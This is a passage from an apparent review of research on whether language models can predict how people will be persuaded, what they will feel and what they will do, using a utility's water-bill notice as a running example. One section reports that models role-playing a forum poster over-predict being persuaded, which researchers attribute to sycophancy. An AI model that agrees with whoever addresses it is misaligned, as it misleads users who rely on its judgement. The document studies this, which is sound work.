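Some of the disagreement with people is due to the label. A delta records that a poster publicly acknowledged a change of view in response to one reply. Posters may also have changed their minds later in the exchange, or without saying so, and a model that predicted success in those cases would be marked wrong. A delta can also mark either a partial concession or a complete reversal. The models' errors therefore don't fully explain the low scores, but the differences between what persuades people and what persuades models are harder to explain by missing deltas. People who post on the forum have also invited others to argue with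 them, unlike most recipients of a utility's notice.

### Playing the person or observing them

For the results so far, Chen and colleagues told the model it was the original poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view. They also tried a version in which the model was an outside observer predicting whether the poster's view had changed. The post, the reply and nearly all the instructions stayed the same.

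All eight models predicted success less often when they observed than when they played the poster. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which predicted success for about 80% of the replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer. Its accuracy hardly changed (54% and 53%), because it wrongly predicted success for most of the failed replies as the poster and failure for most of the successful ones as an observer.

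Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model that plays the poster receives the reply as a message addressed to it, and its training favours agreeing. A model acting as an observer isn't being addressed, so it has nobody to agree with. People tend to err differently, since they usually think persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

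Silicon samples nearly always use role-play, which may be one reason why simulated people change their minds too often, though models differ a great deal. GLM-4.7 was already hard to persuade when it played the poster, and it gave the same answer in both roles 90% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemini. The observer prompt also brought the influence of most textual features closer to what Chen and colleagues found in people, so it may be the better starting point, but a utility could learn more by running both prompts. If the predicted share of people who change their minds falls from 80% to 20% when the prompt changes, neither figure is a reliable estimate for real customers.

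False alarms matter more outside a balanced test. Suppose the notice would win over 50 of 1,000 customers who oppose the charge, and the utility uses Gemini in the poster's role to find them. At the error rates in Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini would correctly identify 42 of the 50 but also wrongly flag about 714 of the other 950. Fewer than 6% of the customers it flagged would change their minds, compared with 5% of customers chosen at random.

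### What a fuller record of the person adds

If demographic descriptions can't supply a person's starting view, a digital twin built from a long record of that person might. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested this in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share an article to views on hiring by algorithm. The 1,784 participants came from Toubia and colleagues' panel, whose members had each answered more than 500 questions. Each participant's twin, based mainly on GPT-4.1, received all of that person's answers and then took the same new studies. The studies mostly measured what people thought or would do, not whether an argument had changed their minds, so they test whether a twin can supply the starting view.

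Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
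| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between predictions made with the hundreds of extra answers and those made with 14 demographic facts. For comparison, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, cites a score of 0.817 for members of the same panel who answered a different set of questions twice.

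The full record did improve the correlation, which here measures whether the twins put people in the right order on each question. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The predictions from demographic descriptions are 3 for both people, and those from the full records might be 3 and 5. All four predictions are wrong by 1 point, but those from the full records put the two people in the right order.

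Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers. First, the twins weren't individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer, on average, to the answers of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. Second, the twins' answers were stereotyped, since they were even closer to answers based on demographics alone. Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income.

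The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and more willingness to pay taxes for health care. Correlations between the twins' and people's answers were also lower on political outcomes and where one answer was more socially acceptable. Both findings matter to a utility asking customers to pay more for a public service, because its twins might overstate how readily customers would accept the charge.

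The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represented, and they tended to answer factual questions perfectly and choose the options that careful calculation would favor. This could make a twin either less or more responsive to a persuasive message than the real person. A notice explaining the cost of replacing a water main adds little for a twin that already has that information in its model, but the twin may also process the explanation more fully than a customer who reads only the first two lines.

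The twins in Park and colleagues' study were better at predicting individuals' answers. With only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5's answers matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, but the questions were also closer to what the participants had already talked about. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

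A much shorter interview can also be useful. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of twins based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. For the utility, a few minutes about bills and water supply would probably help more than two hours about a customer's life.

A better model may not extract much more from a general record like the one Peng and colleagues used. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The records were long but contained only limited information about how someone would respond to something new.

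A correlation of about 0.2 can still be useful for sorting a large group. Suppose customers' ratings of the water charge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the twins' predictions correlate with those ratings at 0.2. The tenth of customers with the highest predictions would then rate the charge about 9 points above average. That could help the utility decide whom to invite to a meeting about the charge. For any one customer, however, the prediction reduces the standard deviation of the likely ratings only from 25 points to 24.5.

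## Predicting emotional reactions

A notice can persuade a customer to accept the water charge and still frighten her, so the utility may also want to know how the notice will make people feel. Tests of persuasion don't measure this. For example, the models that undervalued emotional appeals on r/changemyview were predicting whether a reply would change the poster's view, and the data didn't record how the reply made the poster feel.

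### Expressed, perceived and felt emotion

Studies of language models and emotion often don't distinguish between expressed, perceived and felt emotion. Expressed emotion is what the wording of a text conveys, such as mild regret in a utility's notice to customers. Perceived emotion is what outside readers attribute to the text when asked to label or rate it, and most of them might call the notice neutral. Felt emotion is what a recipient reports feeling. A pensioner who opens the notice a week after a rent increase may panic, although neither the wording nor the ratings would suggest it.

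Researchers also study how to infer what the writer of a text felt, as a utility company would need to do to judge how angry a complaint is. Forecasting how a customer will react to a notice she hasn't read is a different task, because the notice, unlike a complaint she wrote, contains no evidence about her feelings.

Some researchers describe emotional reactions with named categories, such as anger or relief, and others use scales. The valence scale runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and the arousal scale runs from calm to activated. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so these two scales don't separate them well. A third scale, dominance, runs from feeling powerless to feeling in control.

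Language models are fairly good at recognizing expressed emotion. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), language models labelled the emotions in arguments between buyers and sellers. In some cases, these labels alone explained about 35% of the variation in how the parties judged the outcome. But the models read the whole argument, whereas the writer of a message has to choose the wording before anyone replies.

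The tone of a text can also be a poor guide to the reaction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-E²*, asked 36 people how they would feel on reading each of 3,111 short texts, and used an automatic classifier to label the emotion each text expressed. Among social media posts, 82% of those with a neutral label and 59% of those with a positive one drew a mainly negative reaction. Among stories from everyday life, 43% of those with a negative label drew a mainly positive reaction. Some of these differences may be the classifier's mistakes, since the original writers never said what they had meant to express. Even so, the utility shouldn't assume that people will react neutrally to a notice because its wording is neutral.

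### Average ratings

Models predict average ratings of simple material well. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had several models rate words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. They ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and compared its average rating of each item with the human average. On one standard set of images, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. For single words, the correlations were 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal and between 0.89 and 0.93 for five named emotions, including happiness and fear.

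These results may overstate how well a model would rate new material. The human ratings have been public for years, so some of them may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Standard sets also cover a wide range of emotions, which makes their items easier to rank than three drafts of a letter.

Emotional reactions to ordinary sentences are harder to predict. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a collection of English text that several people had rated from 1 to 5.

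| Model | Valence (correlation) | Arousal (correlation) | Mean absolute error, all scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Qwen3-8B was the worst of the four models at ranking the sentences but had the smallest error, so the choice of model depends on whether the utility wants to compare drafts or estimate a rating. Stronger models might do better than these four small ones, but the sentences are closer to a water notice than photographs are, and the best correlation for arousal was only 0.34.

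### Missing disagreement

An average rating can hide the reactions the utility most needs to know about. If 90 readers find the notice neutral and 10 find it alarming, the notice will look harmless by both its average rating and its most common label. A simulation could reveal those 10 only if its answers varied as much as people's do, but in Ogg and colleagues' tests, the models' repeated ratings of an item varied less than the human ratings in every comparison.

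Inoshita and colleagues examined this disagreement in 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five human raters had labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions plus neutral. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the share of answers naming each emotion with the share of raters who had chosen it.

The models did best on emotions that people name openly. Across the four models, the correlation between the two shares was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.48 to 0.66 for love. It was only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.05 to 0.18 for realization, which readers often have to infer from context. A comment that contains "thank you" is easy to label, whereas "so that's where the money went" might express realization, annoyance or both. Three of the four models also chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose neutral less often.

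To measure how divided the answers were, the researchers used entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of answers that name a given emotion. Suppose three of five raters call a customer's comment annoyed and two call it amused. The entropy is 0.97. If a model answers "annoyed" all 40 times, its entropy is 0, although it has picked the most common label.

Across the comments, the correlation between human and model entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24, so the models' answers were only slightly more divided when people disagreed. A much smaller model trained on human labels from the same collection reached 0.47. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers from one model are a rough substitute for a group of people. A model's answers vary because the software chooses words partly at random, not because of the different experiences that lead people to disagree.

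Using several models or personas probably won't restore the missing variety. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 Americans and eight models rated 270 everyday situations on 17 questions, such as how pleasant a situation was or how much effort it took. The researchers specified the emotion felt in each situation, so the ratings measured how much the experience of a single emotion, such as anger, can vary. The models gave more similar ratings than people did to situations involving the same emotion, and their ratings differed more sharply between emotions. Ratings also varied less between models than between different groups of people.

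Participants who differed from others in one half of their ratings tended to differ in the same way in the other half (correlation 0.66), so much of the variety among people was real and not due to careless answers. Demographic personas changed the models' ratings but did not make their pattern more like that of people's ratings. A utility that tests its notice on 50 personas may therefore get 50 versions of the same typical reaction.

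### What writers and speakers said they felt

Models do very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. The tests' designers decide which answers are correct, but to find out what a particular person feels, researchers have to ask that person.

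For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using 28 categories. Other people and five models then labelled the same posts. The researchers measured precision, the share of the labeller's chosen emotions that the writer had also chosen, and recall, the share of the writer's chosen emotions that the labeller also chose. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

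| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by majority vote | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of the writer's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a higher F1 score than either group of people because they found more of the writers' emotions. The emotions they named were no more likely to be right than those named by people similar to the writer. Adding the writer's demographic details to the prompt helped only slightly. In *CAREBench* (2026), a Claude model also outscored human outsiders, with an average F1 of 0.51 against 0.45 across ten negative emotions. It scored 0.81 for sadness but only 0.24 for disgust, where people scored 0.32.

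The task isn't easy even when models read longer texts and can choose their own words. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 33,000 Reddit posts containing a statement like "I feel afraid", removed the emotion word and asked 14 language models, including GPT-4o, to supply it. The posts averaged 259 words and covered 251 emotions. In one, a person who had just won a film role felt afraid because the director didn't know they lacked acting experience.

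The models rarely chose the writer's exact word, but this is a strict test, since "scared" would be wrong if the writer had put "afraid". Shu and colleagues therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions, and some models came closer on this measure. Showing the models examples also helped. But even under the best settings, the models sometimes gave a generally plausible emotion instead of the one the writer's circumstances implied.

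With speech, the results depend heavily on the scale. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used 273 recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated their own valence and arousal. They scored the predictions by concordance, which requires agreement in size as well as a high correlation:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of predictions + variance of ratings + squared difference between their averages)

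Predictions that follow the ratings perfectly but are all one standard deviation too high have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only 0.67. Working from transcripts, gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Human observers' average ratings scored about the same for valence (0.35) and lower for arousal (−0.18). The model's low scores may therefore be due more to how little people reveal of what they feel than to the model's own limits.

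Predictions of valence were much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues used gpt-oss-20B to score each recording's personal significance from 1 to 5. The concordance of the model's valence predictions was 0.8 at the highest level, 0.49 at the next and near zero at the two lowest. But the same model rated both significance and emotion, so it may have given its top significance scores to speakers whose feelings were easiest to read. The researchers checked a tenth of the significance scores by hand for obvious errors.

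Arousal was easier to predict in a second set of recordings, where actors rated themselves after watching their own performances. A model using the audio reached 0.53, and gpt-oss-20B reached 0.24 using the words. People who watch a recording of themselves may judge their feelings partly as an observer would, which would make their ratings more predictable. Acting may also make feelings more visible than they are in ordinary conversation.

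Newer models have similar trouble in live conversations. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 Americans held 200 text conversations with language models and marked changes in their own mood as they went. Eleven models later read the conversations one turn at a time and tried to identify those moods from a list of 20 emotion words. Their F1 scores for exact matches ranged from 0.11 to 0.14. With partial credit for similar emotions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.28.

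The models did worst on conversations that left the participant in a worse mood, which is when a correct reading would be most useful. They scored 0.20 on these and 0.29 on conversations that improved the participant's mood. They also scored lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.20, against 0.31 for the others). That gap may reflect a few individuals, since one group had five people and the other had six. Adding a psychological profile of the participant didn't improve overall results for most models.

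### Forecasting what readers will feel

In all of these tests, and in some studies of reactions, the model had something the person had written or said. *Team Phoenix at WASSA 2021* (Butala, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition system that predicted people's empathy and distress over news stories with an average correlation of 0.42, but it used essays those people had written in response to the stories. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a system that forecasts the future moods of American service workers from essays they had written over several years. Forecasting how a person's mood will develop is different from predicting how they will react to a new message.

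A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found only three studies in which a model predicted from a text how its readers would feel and researchers compared the predictions with what the readers reported. None of the studies used messages addressed to a particular person.

In *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the UK to rate their reactions to Facebook posts from news outlets. The post explained only 13% of the variation in arousal. Adding 47 facts about the reader, such as age, politics, personality and trust in the media, raised this to 29%, so the reader mattered at least as much as the post. Most of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for all differences between readers that persisted across posts.

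Hu and Collier then had seven models predict the arousal ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that 30 of these people gave. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best. It was exactly right 40% of the time and missed by 0.84 points on average when given a picture of the post and the facts about the reader. Without those facts, it was right 37% of the time. Many predictions fell within one point of the real rating, but Hu and Collier point out that guessing the average rating would probably do about as well by that measure.

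Earlier reactions from the same person helped only when there were many of them. With 32 of a reader's previous ratings, the facts about the reader and a written description of the post, Gemini 1.5 Pro was exactly right 44% of the time. With only four previous ratings, it did worse than with none. All seven models are now old, and a newer one might learn more from a few examples. But the utility probably hasn't recorded how any of its customers felt about even four earlier letters.

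Yang and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.1, on texts that people with different personalities reacted to differently. It had to choose one of seven labels (six emotions and neutral), so a random guess would be right 14% of the time. GPT-5.1 was right 29% of the time without a description of the reader's personality, 27% with one, and 31% when it also reasoned step by step. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers accepted either of its two most likely labels, it was right 49% of the time without the description and 56% with it. The readers were university-educated people aged 18 to 25, so these results may not carry over to a utility's customers.

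The most encouraging results are for predicting a group's average reaction. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults at a Beijing university read literary excerpts in seven parts and rated their own feelings after each part on scales from 1 to 9. Each excerpt had about 11 readers on average. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the same parts in order without seeing later ones. The table compares GPT-5.6-sol's ratings with the readers' average, and shows how closely a typical reader's ratings followed the average of the other readers.

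| Correlation over the seven parts | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A typical reader | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

This doesn't show that the model understands readers better than they understand one another, because a single reader's ratings include personal differences that an average mostly leaves out.

Some of the agreement also arises because arousal tends to build up over the course of an excerpt, whatever it is about. A forecast based only on how readers had reacted to the same part of the other 38 excerpts had a correlation of 0.47 for arousal. Su and colleagues therefore looked at places where readers' feelings clearly moved against this pattern. The three models got the direction right 69–76% of the time for valence and 53–68% for arousal and dominance, where chance would give 50%. The models were therefore responding to the particular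 text, at least for valence, though they may already have known some of the published works.

The models predicted the size of the ratings less accurately. GPT-5.6-sol rated the excerpts as less pleasant than readers did, by an average of 0.7 points. Its typical error was 1.3 points for valence and 1.0 for arousal. A simple formula based on the position in the text and a dictionary of emotional words had errors of 0.7 and 0.5 points, smaller than those of any of the three models. The utility might use such a model to find the paragraph where readers' mood is likely to drop, but it shouldn't rely on the model to estimate how upset they will be.

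### Messages to a particular person

The search found no study that had a model predict someone's distress, anger or comfort before they received a personal message and then asked them how they felt. Several studies include parts of such a test. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read supportive replies about verbal harassment and rated how able they felt to cope. The average rating was 5.45 for replies from language models, 3.83 for those from human experts and 3.96 for those from other people. Models can evidently write replies that most people find comforting, but these results don't show whether they can predict which reply will upset a particular person.

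A model's judgement of how caring a message sounds is only weakly related to the effect on the recipient. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used a language model to score the empathy in 237 conversations between people and a chatbot that coached them in physical activity. The statistically significant correlations between these scores and users' own reports of usefulness, confidence and intention to follow the advice ranged from 0.14 to 0.25. The highest accounts for about 6% of the variation in those reports. The model scored the conversations after they had taken place, so it was not predicting reactions in advance.

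Human judges have the same problem. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that ordinary raters agreed only modestly with support seekers about how understood, accepted or cared for the seekers had felt, with a typical kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for trained experts. This may be partly because the seekers mostly gave high ratings, which left little variation to predict. Still, the utility can't assume that its communications staff would judge reactions better than a model.

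Choosing between replies is closer to the utility's task, and *AttuneBench* tested whether models could predict which of two replies a participant preferred. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the 11 models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. When three people tried the same task on seven of the conversations, they were right between 50% and 72% of the time. But a preferred reply isn't necessarily the least upsetting one, and the participants had written one of the candidate replies themselves.

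Strong negative reactions may also be too rare for an ordinary accuracy score to show whether a model can predict them. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people rated messages that language models had written for scenarios about physical activity. Average ratings for anger, annoyance, frustration, sadness and fear were all between 1.25 and 1.84, while happiness averaged 4.05. If distress at the water notice is as rare, a model that predicts no distress for anyone will have a small average error even though it misses every customer who is distressed.

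## Predicting what people do

A customer can find the water notice upsetting and still pay on time, or say in a survey that the charge is fair and then leave the bill unpaid. A stated response is what people say they think, feel or would do, and a revealed response is what records show they did. The utility's income and workload depend mostly on revealed responses, such as payments, phone calls and cancelled direct debits. Simulated people tend to act on their opinions more consistently than real people do, so a model that predicts opinions well may still predict behaviour badly.

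### Which headline gets more clicks

Clicking on headlines is one of the few behaviours with a large public record of randomized experiments. The website Upworthy routinely showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks on each. According to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on using language models in such experiments, the public archive of these tests covers 32,487 experiments, in which people saw headlines and images 538 million times and clicked 8.2 million times, or about 1.5% of the time.

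In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used this archive to compare models asked for a prediction with models fine-tuned on clicks. The headlines in each comparison had the same article, picture and opening paragraph, so only their wording differed. They fine-tuned on experiments from before October 2014 and evaluated the models on later ones. From each later experiment they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, dropping experiments without a statistically significant difference. This left 2,892 pairs, on which random guessing would be right half the time.

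| Method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked after seeing ten similar pairs with the winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

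Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did barely better than chance when simply asked for a prediction. After training on clicks, it was right on 86.5% of the pairs. Even a model with about a thirteenth as many parameters beat Opus after training on clicks. Having Opus reason at length and taking a majority vote over five answers hardly helped. It got 73.7% of a 600-pair subset right, about the same as the simple classifier.

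The prompts also differed. Qwen was asked to imagine scrolling through a feed and choose a headline, while Opus was asked which headline had received more clicks. When Qwen was asked Opus's question, its accuracy rose only to 57.0%, so the wording explains little of the gap between the two models. The wording mattered more for Claude Haiku 5.5, which was right about 61% of the time when asked to predict clicks and 51% when asked to choose as a reader.

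The 86.5% accuracy applies to pairs with a clear winner. When the trained Qwen3-8B had to pick the best of all the headlines tested on an article, about four on average, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the misses are probably due to noise in the measured click rates. If the utility used such a model to choose among four subject lines for an email, its accuracy would probably be closer to 46%.

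### How the models learned from clicks

An article about a popular subject attracts clicks whatever its headline, so a model trained on raw click rates would partly learn which subjects are popular. One of Jung and An's training methods avoids this by splitting the click rate into two parts:

click rate = σ(article appeal + headline appeal)

The function σ converts any number into a rate between 0 and 1. The article's appeal is the same for all of its headlines, and the model estimates each headline's appeal from the wording alone. Suppose two headlines for one article have click rates of 2% and 3%, and two for another article have 0.4% and 0.6%. The better headline's click rate is 50% higher in both cases, so the model learns nearly the same difference in headline appeal from each pair, although the first article's click rates are five times as high.

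The version that scored 86.5% was instead shown an article's headlines together and trained to give each one a probability equal to its share of their combined click rate. For the first article, those shares would be 40% and 60%. The method with separate appeals scored 87.4%, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Both methods need a lot of data. The full training set had 7,537 groups of headlines. The share-based model's accuracy fell to 77.8% when it was trained on a quarter of them, or nearly 1,900 groups, which is still far more than a utility is likely to have tested.

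The archive is public, so Qwen3-8B's original training data may include some of it. Jung and An gave the model, without further training, the first half of each of 600 headlines, and it completed only one exactly. They didn't test whether it could recall click counts. They didn't test Opus for recall either, but recalling winning headlines could only have narrowed its gap with the models given further training.

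### The appeal of question marks

To explain the wrong answers, Jung and An checked which headline features each model favoured. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark usually lost to those without, and the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.174. When Qwen3-8B chose as a reader, the correlation was +0.075, so it favoured the headlines that people clicked less. It still did so when asked about click rates instead. Opus favoured headlines without question marks, but less than half as strongly as real readers did (−0.072). A version of Qwen3-8B trained on pairs of headlines came close to the real figure, at −0.165.

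In one test, 1.20% of people clicked on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Only 0.27% clicked on a headline for the same article that mentioned Batman's trauma and ended with "What gives?" Opus and the untrained Qwen3-8B both chose the question, and the trained model chose the winner. (Jung and An picked this example from the pairs that both asked models got wrong, so it illustrates the error but says nothing about how common it is.)

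Jung and An describe the models' preference for question headlines as a stated preference, one that people might express but not act on. However, they did not survey anyone, so it is unknown whether readers would say they prefer such headlines. The models' preference could be one that people neither state nor act on.

A small model choosing an email subject line for the utility might recommend "Why is your water bill changing?" over a plain statement of the new price. The Upworthy results are a reason to distrust that advice, but they don't justify banning questions, because they come from one English-language publisher between 2013 and 2015. Most of its readers came from social media, where they chose what to read out of interest, and people may open messages about their bills for other reasons.

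### News, videos and likes

Training on behaviour was less useful when Jung and An made the same comparison with records from Microsoft's news site and two Chinese video platforms.

| What the model had to predict | Chance | Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article clicked, from headlines only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News article clicked, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
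| Video watched for longer, from captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Video watched for longer, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| High or low rate of likes, from title and category | 50% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| High or low rate of likes, with descriptions of the video's frames | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |

For the news site, the models had to predict which article in a list of up to five a particular reader had clicked. Showing the models up to ten headlines that the reader had clicked before improved both by about nine percentage points, and the trained model was then no better than Sonnet. To predict which customers will open an email, the utility may likewise gain more from a record of the emails each customer has opened before than from a specially trained model.

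No method predicted watch time well. A caption may contain too little information about whether someone will keep watching. The viewer's history improved Sonnet's predictions but not those of the trained model, which may not have learned to use it.

Training helped most with predicting likes, where it added 20 points on 200 new videos when the models had descriptions of the frames. On an earlier sample of 942 videos, the trained model was right 71.8% of the time from the title and category, only slightly better than the 68.6% for a formula that used only the video's length.

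In the news and likes data, unlike in the headline tests, a recommendation system decided who saw which items, so a model may learn partly what the system promotes.

### Panels of personas

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether a varied panel of simulated people predicts an audience's reaction better than a single prompt, using 190 Upworthy experiments with a clear winner. Ten demographic personas each rated how likely they were to click each headline, three times per headline. For comparison, the same model rated each headline 30 times as a generic reader with no description. The headline with the highest average rating was the prediction.

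| | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% correct | 54.8% correct |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% correct | 61.7% correct |

In a larger set of the same kind of tests, random guessing would have been right about 30% of the time, so the models kept only part of their predictive ability when using the panel. Upworthy's random assignment was faulty for some months in 2013 and 2014, but the generic reader still did better when Maiorano excluded those months. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools for simulating audiences, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the unfavourable result.

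The experiment doesn't show why the panel did worse, or that all personas would. In a supplementary comparison on Reddit titles, the panel picked the best title 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%, though those data didn't come from randomized tests and the collection methods may have differed. Jung and An also tried personas, derived from groups of real winning headlines and weighted with click data. Sonnet 5.5 with these personas was right on 71.0% of the 600-pair subset, about the same as Opus without personas (70.2%). Personas fitted to behaviour may therefore avoid the loss, but they brought no clear gain. It makes sense to run the generic prompt alongside any paid simulated panel, since it costs almost nothing.

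Personas have a clearer purpose when the aim is to predict individuals. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 1,511 people in Serbia whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or not react to each of 56 social media posts. These were survey answers, not recorded activity on a platform, so they are closer to stated than to revealed responses. The researchers then described each person to 27 language models, which predicted that person's reactions.

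The predictions matched people's actual reactions 70.7% of the time, but that number is hard to judge because some reactions are much more common than others. In a second test, the models had to choose between like and dislike. The researchers scored this test with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual answers when both are yes or no. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts "like", no matter how many of the posts people liked.

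The language models scored 0.29, and a conventional classifier that weighs the words in a text scored 0.36. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier was trained on human reactions and the language models were not. Still, it shows that a program can predict these reactions at least as well without role-playing the person.

### Simulated product tests

Online shops constantly run A/B tests, randomized experiments that compare two versions of a page or advertisement. Each test takes weeks and may show customers a worse version. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large e-commerce service. For each test, they built digital twins of 1,000 customers who had taken part, showed every twin both versions, and had a general-purpose model decide whether the twin would click.

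The simulation greatly exaggerated the effects, and its average error was several times the size of a typical real effect. It got the direction right in 70% of the tests. Always predicting that the new version would win was right in 57%, and the simulation leaned towards that prediction. The real effects were so small that a repeat of the experiment with real customers would have agreed with the original on direction only about 69% of the time. If the noise in the two runs is independent, even somebody who knew every true direction would have matched at most about 81% of the measured ones, so a set of 67 such tests can't easily separate a good forecaster from a poor one.

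A company uses the test to decide whether to launch a version, reject it or call the result inconclusive. The simulation led to the same decision as the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

Hut and Masoero then corrected the sizes of the predicted effects with data from before each test. They had the twins predict clicks in that earlier period and fitted a curve from the simulated click rates to the customers' real ones. On 16 of the tests, the curve cut the squared error about 77-fold after allowing for measurement noise, which makes the typical error about nine times smaller. The uncorrected predictions were very poor, though, and a correction that shrinks every predicted effect almost to zero would also do well when the true effects are tiny. Hut and Masoero don't compare their results with a forecast of zero, so the smaller error doesn't establish that the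 corrected simulation can be used to distinguish good versions from bad ones.

### Customers who don't buy

Simulated people also rarely lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for their child. Payment records showed that 793 of these customers bought the service.

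Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at several points each and had Claude write the customer's next message from the conversation so far and a demographic profile. Chen then used another prompt to sort the real and simulated messages into stages, from resisting to deciding to buy.

| Customers who never bought | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
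| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

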